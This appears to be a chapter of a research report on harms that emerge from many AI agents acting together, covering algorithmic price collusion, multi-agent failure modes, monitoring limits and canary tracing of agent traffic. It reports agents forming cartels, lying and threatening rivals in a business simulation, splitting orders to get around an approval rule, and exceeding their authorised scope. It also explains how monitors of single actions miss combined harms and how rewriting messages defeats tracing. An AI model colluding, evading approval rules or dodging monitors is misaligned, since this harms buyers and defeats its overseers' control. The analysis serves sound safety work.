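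Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that repeats actions that have worked well before. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. They punished a rival that cut its price, then gradually returned to the old price. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, which these programs never made. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a real shop would lose a lot of money in the meantime.

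Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent's main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. After each round, each agent received both firms' prices but no information about whether its competitor was a person or a program. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

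Small changes in the wording of the instructions altered how much buyers paid. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on profit, the two firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then raised their prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, which is evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices high. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

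Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes both as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because fierce competition would also lead sellers of identical goods to charge the same price. The harm to buyers depends on how far above the wholesale price the agents settled, and Anthropic gives no figure.

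The agents with the private channel are poor examples of well-behaved agents, because they made the kind of agreement that competition law forbids. A monitor that read their messages could catch it. The agents that used only the public board were well-behaved by the definition used here, since each had permission to set a price, pursued the profit its operator wanted and deceived nobody. Any harm they did was aggregate, because one shop's high price costs buyers little when another shop sells for less.

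An agent that punishes price cuts is arguably no more innocent than a human manager who does the same. Economists call that strategy collusion even without an agreement, as Calvano and colleagues explain. But the agent's operator may not know about it. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude, hears that it wouldn't, and uses it in good faith. If several merchants do the same, their customers may still pay more.

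### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments used simplified markets, often with identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the agents to see how long high prices would last. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The researchers instructed the "patient" agents to value future profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
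|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size barely did, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A market with many sellers, or with different kinds of software, therefore seems less at risk than one with two or three similar sellers. However, Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when firms used different pricing agents.

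How an operator sets up an agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most standard learning programs drive prices down. Language-model agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price each round kept prices high when they competed with one another. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose a range of prices for software to draw from, moved towards competitive prices. When agents with different set-ups competed, prices stayed high in some markets. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and warn that regulators who examine only the prompt and the model could miss the cause of high prices.

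Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations in which margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing, which fits the idea that similarity matters. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues say such systems are too new to have produced much public data. Real sellers face changing costs and new competitors, which could undermine high prices that last for 300 rounds in a laboratory.

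### One correction for every agent

Similarity has advantages. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle failed because they followed different rules, and identical models would have moved to the same side. Similar agents are also easier to predict. If the savings agents all respond to interest rates, the bank can watch its rivals' rates and raise cash before a day of heavy withdrawals.

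A developer may also be able to correct all the agents at once. If the savings agents ran on one company's software, an update could spread the 1,100 transfers over a week, or about 157 a day, well within the bank's limit of 300. If they ran on thousands of different programs, somebody would have to find and change each one. In Anthropic's experiment, telling each agent to put its own number in the branch name would probably have prevented the 18 identical names.

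But a faulty update would reach every agent just as quickly, and a correction requires someone to know it is needed and someone to control all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. If the savings agents came from ten companies and shared only the comparison site, no one developer could spread out the transfers, though the site might stagger its updates.

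Correcting pricing agents would cost their operators money, so a seller that earns more at a price of 16 than at 11 has little reason to tell its agents not to collude, even if the instruction would work. Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, which suggests that a sentence in the prompt could help. But *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that such instructions may fail when agents have an incentive to collude, while rules that outside software enforces as the agents run can reduce collusion.

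Variety also has a downside, because some of the alternative models may be worse. If a mixture of models made each savings agent move money on 1.5% of days instead of 1%, the bank would average 150 transfers a day. But if the mixture also removed the correlation between agents, the standard deviation would be only about 12, and cash for 300 transfers would almost always be enough. The mixture would therefore be safer for a bank that fails above 300 transfers, but a bank that can survive any number would prefer the agents that move money less often.

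## Why designers do not foresee these effects

The bank could have calculated its risk in a few minutes if it had known how often its customers' agents acted together. The companies that built the agents had no particular reason to find out. Developers mostly test one agent at a time, and when they specify the parts of a system, they don't always consider how those parts will affect one another. After release, the number of agents grows and the tools they use change. The harm also often falls on somebody else, so the people best placed to look for it have little reason to.

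### What tests leave out

A developer who tests the price-checker might run 20 copies against a replica of a retailer's website. Together they send one request every 15 seconds, about 0.13% of what the retailer's server can handle. The test would need 15,000 copies to make the server fail.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines groups of agents that a single organisation controls. It concludes that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", and uses invented examples to describe six ways a group can fail.

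| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials and book trucks to match |
| Communication failure | One agent reports that an electricity substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another tells the public that power is back to normal |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new scheme |
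| Conformity bias | A panel of agents adopts the first confident suggestion and drops the alternatives |
| Deficient theory of mind (failing to allow for what other agents know or will do) | One agent orders extra stock for a craze while another raises the price so far that sales stop |
| Mixed motives | One agent builds up stock to avoid shortages while another delays orders to save cash |

Some of these examples depend on an error or on an agent evading a rule. The misread forecast is an ordinary error that a person could catch by checking one number. In the last example, the stock agent eventually splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 to get around an approval rule that starts at $10,000. The craze for old games consoles is a better example of harm from reasonable actions. After a forecast that demand will rise by 300%, the ordering agent buys enough consoles to meet the demand expected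 at the current price, and the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Either response would make sense alone, but together they leave the company with a warehouse full of consoles that few people will buy at three and a half times the old price.

Reid and colleagues judge tests by their validity, which is whether a test supports the conclusion that somebody draws from it. They distinguish five kinds:

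- Content validity: the test covers the relevant situations.
- Criterion validity: its results match a trusted standard or real outcomes.
- Construct validity: it measures what the tester means to measure.
- External validity: its results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the tester has considered what happens if people rely on a wrong result.

The test with 20 price-checking agents could measure very well how accurately an agent reads prices, but it would provide little evidence about server load with 20,000 agents.

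Simulation is the main tool for testing groups of agents before release, but simulations usually give agents fewer tools, shorter tasks and tidier information than they will have in use. To allow for the difference, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is five, the developer plans for 10%. The factor only helps with failures that appear in the simulation. Twenty price-checkers overload the server in none of the simulated runs, so the developer would still plan for a 0% rate of that failure.

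They also recommend testing in stages, from simulation to an isolated copy of the real system, then a small pilot, then full release with monitoring. Even a small pilot can reveal correlated behavior. Suppose a developer tests 100 savings agents, each of which moves money on 1% of days. If they act independently, the chance of 11 or more transfers on a given day is less than one in 100 million. If they behave like the correlated agents in the bank example, a day with about 11 transfers comes roughly every eleven days. A tester who looked at the daily totals for a month would probably notice this, but one who only checked whether each transfer was correct would not. However, pilots usually involve closer human supervision, which may hide coordination problems.

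Testing whole groups of agents is expensive because there are many possible combinations, and testers have to run each one many times, since identical starting conditions can lead to different results.

### What developers publish about groups

Anderson's August 2026 review of system cards found almost no tests of groups of agents. One of the two exceptions, the business simulation Vending Bench Arena, shows why such tests are useful. According to Anderson, Claude models in the simulation lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Individual agents committed these harmful acts, but it took a competitive setting to bring them out.

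Bisconti and colleagues define "emergent systemic risk" partly as risk that cannot be observed by evaluating a single model. Single-agent tests therefore miss such risks by definition, but it is an open question how much real harm fits that definition.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some evidence that groups can perform very differently from their members. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have been enough to show that the other was better. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups built on the other models in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A developer who had tested only the single agent would have expected almost no mistakes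 from the group.

Anthropic published this as research two weeks before Anderson's post, so a lack of group tests in system cards doesn't mean that developers run none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight days after the post, lists seven main findings in its overview. They cover subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and staying within authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the seven findings concerns how groups of agents behave, though the overview may leave out some tests that OpenAI ran.

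OpenAI also built a test in response to the Hugging Face incident. According to its announcement of Astra, the test measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. But in the incident, agents used one another's methods and cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. A test of one model doesn't measure that influence, though agents that stay within their scope when working alone would at least give others less to copy.

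### Accidents in which every part works

A group test is useful only if the designer includes the interaction that will cause trouble, which may not appear in the specification of any single part. Safety researchers studied this problem in power stations and spacecraft long before language models existed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A pump had stopped, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

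Perrow argued that accidents like this come from two properties of a system. In a system with complex interaction, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little room to pause or try something else. A university has many unexpected interactions but usually has time to deal with them. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff were. AI agents can push a system towards both, because they connect mailboxes, shops and databases that people used to deal with separately, and leave less time between steps.

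The accidents Perrow described start with several small failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, described accidents in which no component fails. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999.

The lander was supposed to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor send a brief false signal of a landing. The software stored that signal. At 40 metres it began to act on the sensor data, found a landing already recorded and switched off the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity would have increased this to about 22 by the time it hit the ground:

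√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22

The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. An engine shutdown in mid-air is the most probable explanation for the crash, but it is unconfirmed because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. If it is right, the sensors behaved as such sensors normally do and the software met its written requirements. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system. Designers should first state what the system must never do, such as cut the engines in mid-air, and then work out how its parts could cause that even when they work correctly.

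The same method would help with the games consoles. The specifications for the ordering and pricing agents could each be complete and still omit the fact that both respond to the same forecast. A rule for the pair could require them to agree on a price before either acts.

Such interactions account for a sizable minority of failures. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite research in which miscoordination between agents made up roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

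### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. After an accident, an analyst can decide that the system must have had both. If no accident has happened, a defender of the theory can say that the system hasn't run long enough.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that the theory doesn't even explain Three Mile Island well. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so before the 1979 accident. Hopkins's explanation is that managers failed to act on this warning.

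NASA's engineers also knew in advance that the lander's leg sensors could give false signals. One requirement for the overall system was that the software ignore early readings, but the detailed requirements for the programmers left out the false signals. Engineers tested the unfolding of the legs, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly, so no false signal appeared. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

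Other research suggests that organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations with few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On the carriers they found overlapping checks, constant training and a rule that even the most junior member of the deck crew could halt flight operations. But a good record can be partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented many close calls with American nuclear weapons, in organisations that had appeared very reliable.

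A carrier also has one commander, a shared purpose and crews who practise the same procedures for months. A company that runs all its own agents could copy much of this, but the 20,000 price-checkers have 20,000 operators, and no operator can halt another's agent.

### Use that changes after release

A designer can test a system properly and still be wrong about it a year later. If 200 people try the price-checker before its launch, they send two requests every three seconds, which the retailer's server handles easily. If 20,000 people use it a year later, they overload the server, even though the code is the same.

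New tools and instructions can also change an agent's behaviour. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues say that anyone who adds a tool or rewords an agent's prompt is effectively testing a different agent. Their 2026 study cites UK AI Security Institute research on tools that agents reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. This suggests that people can add tools faster than before, though it doesn't mean the tools are worse.

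Other people's agents are harder to plan for. Reid and colleagues point out that once customers use their own agents, a company cannot test the resulting system by itself, because it cannot inspect those agents or run them in its test environment. It can build plausible stand-ins, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but copies may be too similar to reveal a conflict like the one between the two driving models.

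Even a system card can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix to the card on 29 September about "dots", a line of always-on agents that use the model. An agent that runs all day can take many more actions for each user than one that waits for a question. OpenAI knew about this change and documented it. A developer can also prepare for growth by asking what would happen at ten or a hundred times the current number of users, since developers usually hope for growth. Tools and agents that other companies haven't built yet are much harder to prepare for.

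### Costs that fall on other people

Looking for aggregate harm costs money, and the party that pays for the search often receives little of the benefit. Suppose a developer can study its agents' combined effects for 20,000 dollars. The study has a 10% chance of revealing a harm of a million dollars that the developer could then prevent at no further cost. The expected benefit to everyone is 100,000 dollars, five times the price of the study. If only 5% of the harm would fall on the developer, through complaints and lost customers, its own expected benefit is 5,000 dollars. In general, the study pays for the developer only if:

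developer's share of the harm > cost of the study / (chance of finding the harm × size of the harm)

The threshold here is 20%. This is the same kind of externality as when one extra request in a queue delays everybody else, except that it affects whether anyone finds out about the harm.

The operator gains from some harms, such as the high price of the kettles. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes collusion between agents as a case where each agent succeeds at the goal it was given, but that goal leaves out the welfare of the wider system.

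People can also bring about a result they dislike. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name. His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most travellers preferred to drive, fly or take a bus, and used the railway mainly when bad weather made the alternatives unreliable. They each chose how to make one journey at a time, and nobody asked them whether the town should keep its trains.

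Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay 20 dollars a year to have a train available on snowy days. Together they would pay 200,000 dollars, more than the 150,000 the railway loses each year, so the town would be better off paying that amount and keeping the service. But the railway collects fares only from people who travel, so the service closes.

The shoppers are in a similar position. If every price-checker loaded the page once an hour, the retailer would receive fewer than six requests a second and its website would work. Most shoppers might accept this. But if only one shopper switches to hourly checks, that shopper learns of price cuts later and still finds the website down. The agent's settings let shoppers choose how often their own agent checks, but give them no way to choose a working website.

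### Responsibility when nobody broke a rule

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may be unable to say which agent caused a harm. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to find. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call this diffuse causation. Better records help in the first two cases. In the third, the only accurate answer is that all the participating agents caused the harm together.

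They propose deciding in advance who will answer for a system, such as its owner or the person who approved it, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one faulty action. This can work within a company but is less useful for thousands of unconnected operators.

English judges considered a similar problem in two cases. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), which concerned a blocked passage, Lord Justice James said that one wheelbarrow left on a path may cause no real inconvenience, but a hundred left by different people may cause a great deal. He thought none of the hundred people could escape liability by saying that his own wheelbarrow did no damage. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two neighbouring businesses played loud organs near a man's house. The judge held both responsible for the combined noise, and stressed that each knew what the other was doing.

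Knowledge matters for agents too. A shopper who has never heard of the other 19,999 is not much like the owners of the organs. A company that provides all 20,000 price-checkers knows how many it runs and can calculate the total, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. If 20 companies each provide 1,000 agents, each company sends only about 3.3 requests a second, and the retailer's server still fails. Each company might honestly believe that its own traffic was harmless until the retailer complained, but that defence is much weaker after a complaint. It is uncertain how courts would apply these old cases to AI agents, but the cases show that courts have sometimes assigned responsibility for a total without finding that any one contribution was harmful.

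### Whether people did foresee them

Some researchers would dispute that a lack of foresight is the problem. Anderson writes of the recent incidents involving groups of agents that "none of this was unanticipated", and cites earlier warnings by Hammond and colleagues. Most of those incidents involved rule-breaking or misuse, but researchers had also predicted many of the harms that permitted actions can cause. On this view, designers could have known about these harms, and often failed to prevent them because of their incentives or priorities.

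Sorting the earlier cases gives a mixed answer:

| Case | What people could have known beforehand | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Price-checkers overload a shop | The number of users and the checking rate give the load | The retailer bears the cost |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Experiments had shown it by 2020 | Sellers gain from it |
| Retries prolong an outage | Engineers had described the pattern by 2021 | Spare capacity is expensive |
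| Two pay reports reveal a salary | Mathematicians had studied such leaks by 2003 | The knowledge didn't reach whoever wrote the rule |
| Two agents leak a contract | Each employee knew only one agent's instructions | Nobody had put the instructions together |
| Savings agents empty a bank | Similar agents might act together | Nobody knew how similar they were |
| The flash crash | Chains of automatic sales were possible | Nobody could see all the trading programs in advance |

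Several of these cases are invented, so the table cannot show which obstacle is most common in practice. It does suggest that the objection is right about the first three. A developer can multiply 20,000 users by 12 checks an hour without a simulation, and a seller can read the published research on pricing agents. With the pay reports, the failure was in communication, similar to the lander case, where a requirement never reached the programmers.

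The objection is weaker for the last three, because predicting a type of harm is easier than predicting when and where it will happen. The catalogue by Hammond and colleagues covered many dangers, and a developer with a small safety team cannot test for all of them. Warnings also look clearer afterwards, because people remember the ones that proved right and forget those about problems that never occurred.

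Incentives and foresight also affect each other. A company that gains nothing from counting its agents' total requests probably won't count them, and can later say truthfully that it did not know about the harm. Where incentives are the obstacle, better tests may change little, because an operator can learn that it is harming others and carry on. Making the operator pay for the harm would give it a reason to look for it. This would help less in the contract case, because fining the two employees would not have helped either of them learn what the other's agent had been asked to do.

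## Why monitoring single actions does not detect them

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a harm the designers did not foresee, even if it judges every action correctly. Combining the records of many agents would often reveal the harm, but those records usually belong to different companies, and the people harmed may not know the cause.

### Requirements that no single run can settle

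A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system, such as everything one price-checker did in a day. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses traces to distinguish two kinds of requirement.

A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails by itself. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable traces. If T is the set of all the traces a system can produce, the system satisfies the property when every trace in T also belongs to P:

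T ⊆ P

Access control is a trace property because an inspector can check from a single trace that whoever requested each operation had the right to it. A rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file is also a trace property. It depends on the order of two steps, but both appear in the same trace.

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. Formally, it is a collection H of acceptable sets, and a system satisfies it when its own set is one of them:

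T ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider use average response time as an example. A requirement that the average within each run be under one second is a trace property. If the average is instead taken over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

Imagine two services that each handle ten runs, with one request per run. Service A answers nine requests in half a second and one in three seconds, so its average of 0.75 seconds is within the promised limit. Service B answers five in half a second and five in three seconds, so its average of 1.75 seconds exceeds the limit. A monitor that judges runs separately can approve Service A only if it accepts both half-second and three-second runs, which means it must also approve every run of Service B.

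In *Model Checking Timed Hyperproperties in Discrete-time Systems*, Bonakdarpour, Prabhakar and Sánchez give another example, a program that leaks a secret through its timing. If the program repeats a step a secret number of times, anyone who times it can work out the number. An inspector has to compare runs with different secrets to find out whether a program leaks this way.

Several of the earlier cases have the same form. The price-checkers' combined limit of 50 requests per second is a hyperproperty of their traces. The two pay reports reveal a salary only to someone who compares them. Clarkson and Schneider describe a general version, in which a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs. A monitor may have to examine k runs together to detect a violation.

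Restricting individual runs doesn't always help. Removing some of a system's possible runs never makes it violate a trace property it satisfied before, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can make the system violate a hyperproperty. If a new filter blocked six of Service A's half-second requests, the remaining four would average 1.125 seconds. The service would no longer meet its promised average, although no request had become slower.

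A stricter trace property can sometimes replace a hyperproperty. If every response takes less than a second, the average response time is also less than a second. If the retailer knew there would never be more than 20,000 price-checkers, it could limit each one to a page load every 500 seconds, which would keep the total to at most 40 a second. But that limit would be needlessly slow for 200 agents, and with 30,000 agents it would allow 60 page loads a second, more than the server can handle.

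### Monitors that remember earlier runs

A monitor can remember what it has examined, and to check the average response time it needs only a running total and a count. The retailer's server log already combines the requests of all 20,000 agents into one trace, and the limit of 50 requests per second is an ordinary trace property of that log. Clarkson and Schneider prove a more general result for requirements where k traces are always enough to show a violation and later events cannot undo it. Such a requirement can be checked on one combined trace at a time by treating k copies of the system as a single system. The monitor's limitation therefore comes from the unit it observes, and a monitor that observes a larger unit can overcome it.

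Even then, a monitor has access to only a finite number of the possible runs, as Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*. No finite record is enough for a final verdict on an average over all runs, because later runs can change the average. Service B, for example, could bring its average below one second with 16 more half-second answers. Companies avoid this problem by promising an average over a fixed period, such as a month, but the monitor then can't give a final answer until the month ends. By contrast, a salary leak is final because no later report can undo it.

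Memory also limits monitoring. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) distinguishes monitoring a fixed number of runs side by side from monitoring an unlimited number one after another. Large groups of agents present both difficulties, because agents run at the same time and operators can add more at any moment.

The obvious method is to store every trace and compare each new one with all the earlier ones. *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, by Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, notes that this method's memory use grows with the number of traces, n, and that a rule about pairs requires about 2n comparisons for each new trace, because either trace can take either role in the rule. Checking 20,000 traces takes about 400 million comparisons in total. The monitor slows down as traces accumulate and eventually runs out of memory.

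A monitor can often avoid much of this work. If all traces must match, it can keep the first and compare every later trace with that one. In one example, conference software must show every submitted paper to every member of the programme committee. Once the monitor has stored the trace of a committee member who saw three submissions, it can discard the traces of the authors who submitted them. In tests on 100,000 randomly generated traces, this method discarded most of them when the requirement was strict enough, though random traces are weak evidence of how much of agents' logs an operator could discard. Some rules allow no such saving. If any two runs with the same input must give the same output, the monitor has to keep the output for every input it has received.

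Rules about groups of unknown size are even harder to monitor. After n traces, a monitor may have to check as many as 2ⁿ subsets, as Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*. With only 40 traces, that is about 1.1 trillion subsets. When traces keep arriving, no method can decide every rule of this kind. The task becomes feasible if later traces can't reverse a verdict. A cap on a total meets this condition, because further requests never lower the total.

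In commercial use, the monitor also has to be fast. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) concerns attackers who split a task among many accounts. The monitor it describes has to gather evidence across millions of users and check that evidence for every new prompt without delaying ordinary users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which monitors often did better when researchers showed them less, so giving a language model more to read isn't a simple solution either.

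These resource demands would not be a problem for the retailer, which can count requests per second with a few bytes of memory. Monitoring takes many more resources when nobody knows beforehand which totals or combinations will matter.

### Signals too weak for any one operator

A monitor that tracks the right total can still fail if it covers too few agents. Suppose 100 letting companies each operate 100 agents, and each agent sets the rent for one flat. After an update to the language model they share, every agent sets its rent 10 dollars a month higher than it otherwise would. Tenants of the 10,000 flats together pay an extra 100,000 dollars a month. An analyst's prediction of the rent for a given flat is typically off by 100 dollars for unrelated reasons, such as a new kitchen.

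The update has shifted each rent by 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too little to notice in one flat. Averaging over N flats reduces the random error by a factor of √N, so the strength of the signal, measured in standard errors, is:

signal = 0.1 × √N

One agent's record gives a signal of 0.1, one company's 100 records give a signal of 1, and all 10,000 records together give a signal of 10. An alarm set to go off at 3 would do so by chance about once in 740 checks, and the pooled records would almost certainly trigger it. If each company checked only its own records, about two of the 100 would get an alarm, and if those two asked the other 98, they would hear that nothing was unusual. If every agent had its own alarm, about 19 of the 10,000 would go off, compared with about 14 if the update had changed nothing, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

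The companies could recover the signal without sharing their raw records. Each could send its own signal, about 1, to someone who adds up the 100 signals and divides by the square root of 100, which again gives 10. A company could also wait for more data. If each month's errors were independent, its signal would reach 3 after nine months, but by then tenants would have paid an extra 900,000 dollars.

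These figures assume that the errors for different flats are independent. If a local employer closes, however, rents fall across the city and the predictions are all wrong in the same direction. The effective number of independent agents, which limited the bank's protection from chance variation, also limits the signal:

signal = 0.1 × √(N / [1 + (N − 1)r])

Here r is the correlation between the errors for any two flats.

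| Correlation r | One agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

If errors have a correlation of 0.01, pooling all 10,000 records gives a signal no stronger than one company's records would give if their errors were independent. Adding more records barely helps, because the signal can never exceed 0.1/√r, where r is the correlation.

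A comparison group of another 10,000 similar flats whose agents had not received the update would solve much of this problem. A closure would affect both groups, so subtracting one average from the other would remove its effect. With a correlation of 0.01 between all the flats, the signal would return to about 7. But if the vendor updates every agent on the same day, there is no comparison group, and an analyst has to separate the effect of the update from everything else that happened that month.

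### Records in different hands

In the rent example, each party has part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can observe | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The rent for one flat | What the rent would have been before the update |
| Letting company | The rents its own agents set | Its rivals' records |
| Model vendor | Requests to its model and the model's answers | The leases that tenants sign, and agents that use other models |
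| Housing authority | Average rents across the city | Which agents set them, and when their model changed |

The vendor may be best placed to detect the effect. If it hosts the model for 4,000 of the agents, its logs could give a signal of 6.3, assuming independent errors, which is enough to detect what most of the letting companies would miss. Dividing the agents among 100 operators therefore doesn't hide the effect if many operators use the same vendor. But the vendor would have to recognise the rents among millions of other conversations, know what each flat used to cost, and have some reason to look. Customers may also object to the vendor analysing their prices. Letting companies have reason to be cautious about sharing prices, since competition law can restrict rivals from exchanging current ones.

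The Hugging Face incident shows how divided records slow an investigation even when the harm is obvious. Chocron and colleagues describe how Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems while OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The companies established who was responsible only when their investigations connected. Hugging Face had its own security staff, but a tenant who pays 10 dollars too much has less reason to investigate and less evidence to work from.

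People who suffer an aggregate harm may not recognise it as one. A traveller who finds every hotel full can't tell whether the rooms are really booked or only held by agents, and an applicant rejected by 20 firms can't tell whether the firms used the same model. Either outcome could have an innocent explanation, such as a busy weekend or a strong field of applicants. If nobody complains, investigators may never compare the records.

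### Tracing traffic to its owner

When an agent floods another company's API, as in the price-monitoring case that Chocron and colleagues describe, investigators can usually find the agent's owner by combining network records, payments and legal orders. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and the researchers argue that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them this way.

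Their proposed method uses canaries, distinctive markers planted to see where they turn up. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a marker where the agent will read it, perhaps a made-up reference code in an API's reply. When the agent passes the reply to its language model, the code enters the model vendor's logs. The authorised body then sends vendors the code and the approximate time the agent read it. Each vendor searches only the sessions active around that time, and can warn, slow down or suspend the matching account. An agent that keeps polling the same API is easy to target because it will return to where the marker was placed.

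The researchers tested the method on simulated conversations, real web pages and an agent that solved hacking exercises. The search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response in the hacking exercises. Web pages were harder, because software often strips or summarises a page before the model receives it. In the reported results, codes in visible text survived more than 60% of the time, even when another language model extracted the content.

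When exact codes don't survive, sessions were marked with combinations of broader features, such as a page's purpose and style or a caller's mood. A classifier then looked for sessions with enough of the planted features. With five features, it found between 96% and 97% of marked sessions in each setting, but it also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of hacking sessions and 10.6% of web pages. If 10,000 web sessions were active during the search, the vendor would have about 1,060 false matches to sort through. Requiring all five features reduced the false matches to 2%, or 200 sessions, but the classifier then found only 86% of the marked pages. The web and hacking results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more to work with.

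The method works less well against deliberate evasion. When an operator who knew the possible features rewrote incoming messages to remove them, the share of marked conversations that the classifier found fell from 96% to 19%. The method also can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. A well-behaved agent could escape it by accident. If, say, the agent wrote a small program that checked the price and called the model only when the price changed, most of the pages the program loaded would never reach the vendor's logs.

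Even a perfect search would not find a culprit among the 20,000 shoppers. If the retailer put one code on its product page for a minute, a search for that code would match about 4,000 agents, all working properly. If the code stayed up for five minutes, the search would match all 20,000. The search could still help if it showed that most of the accounts used the same shopping app, because one company could then change the interval for all of them. If the shoppers had set up their agents separately, the search would only identify people who wanted a refrigerator.

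### Alerts that adjust to the harm

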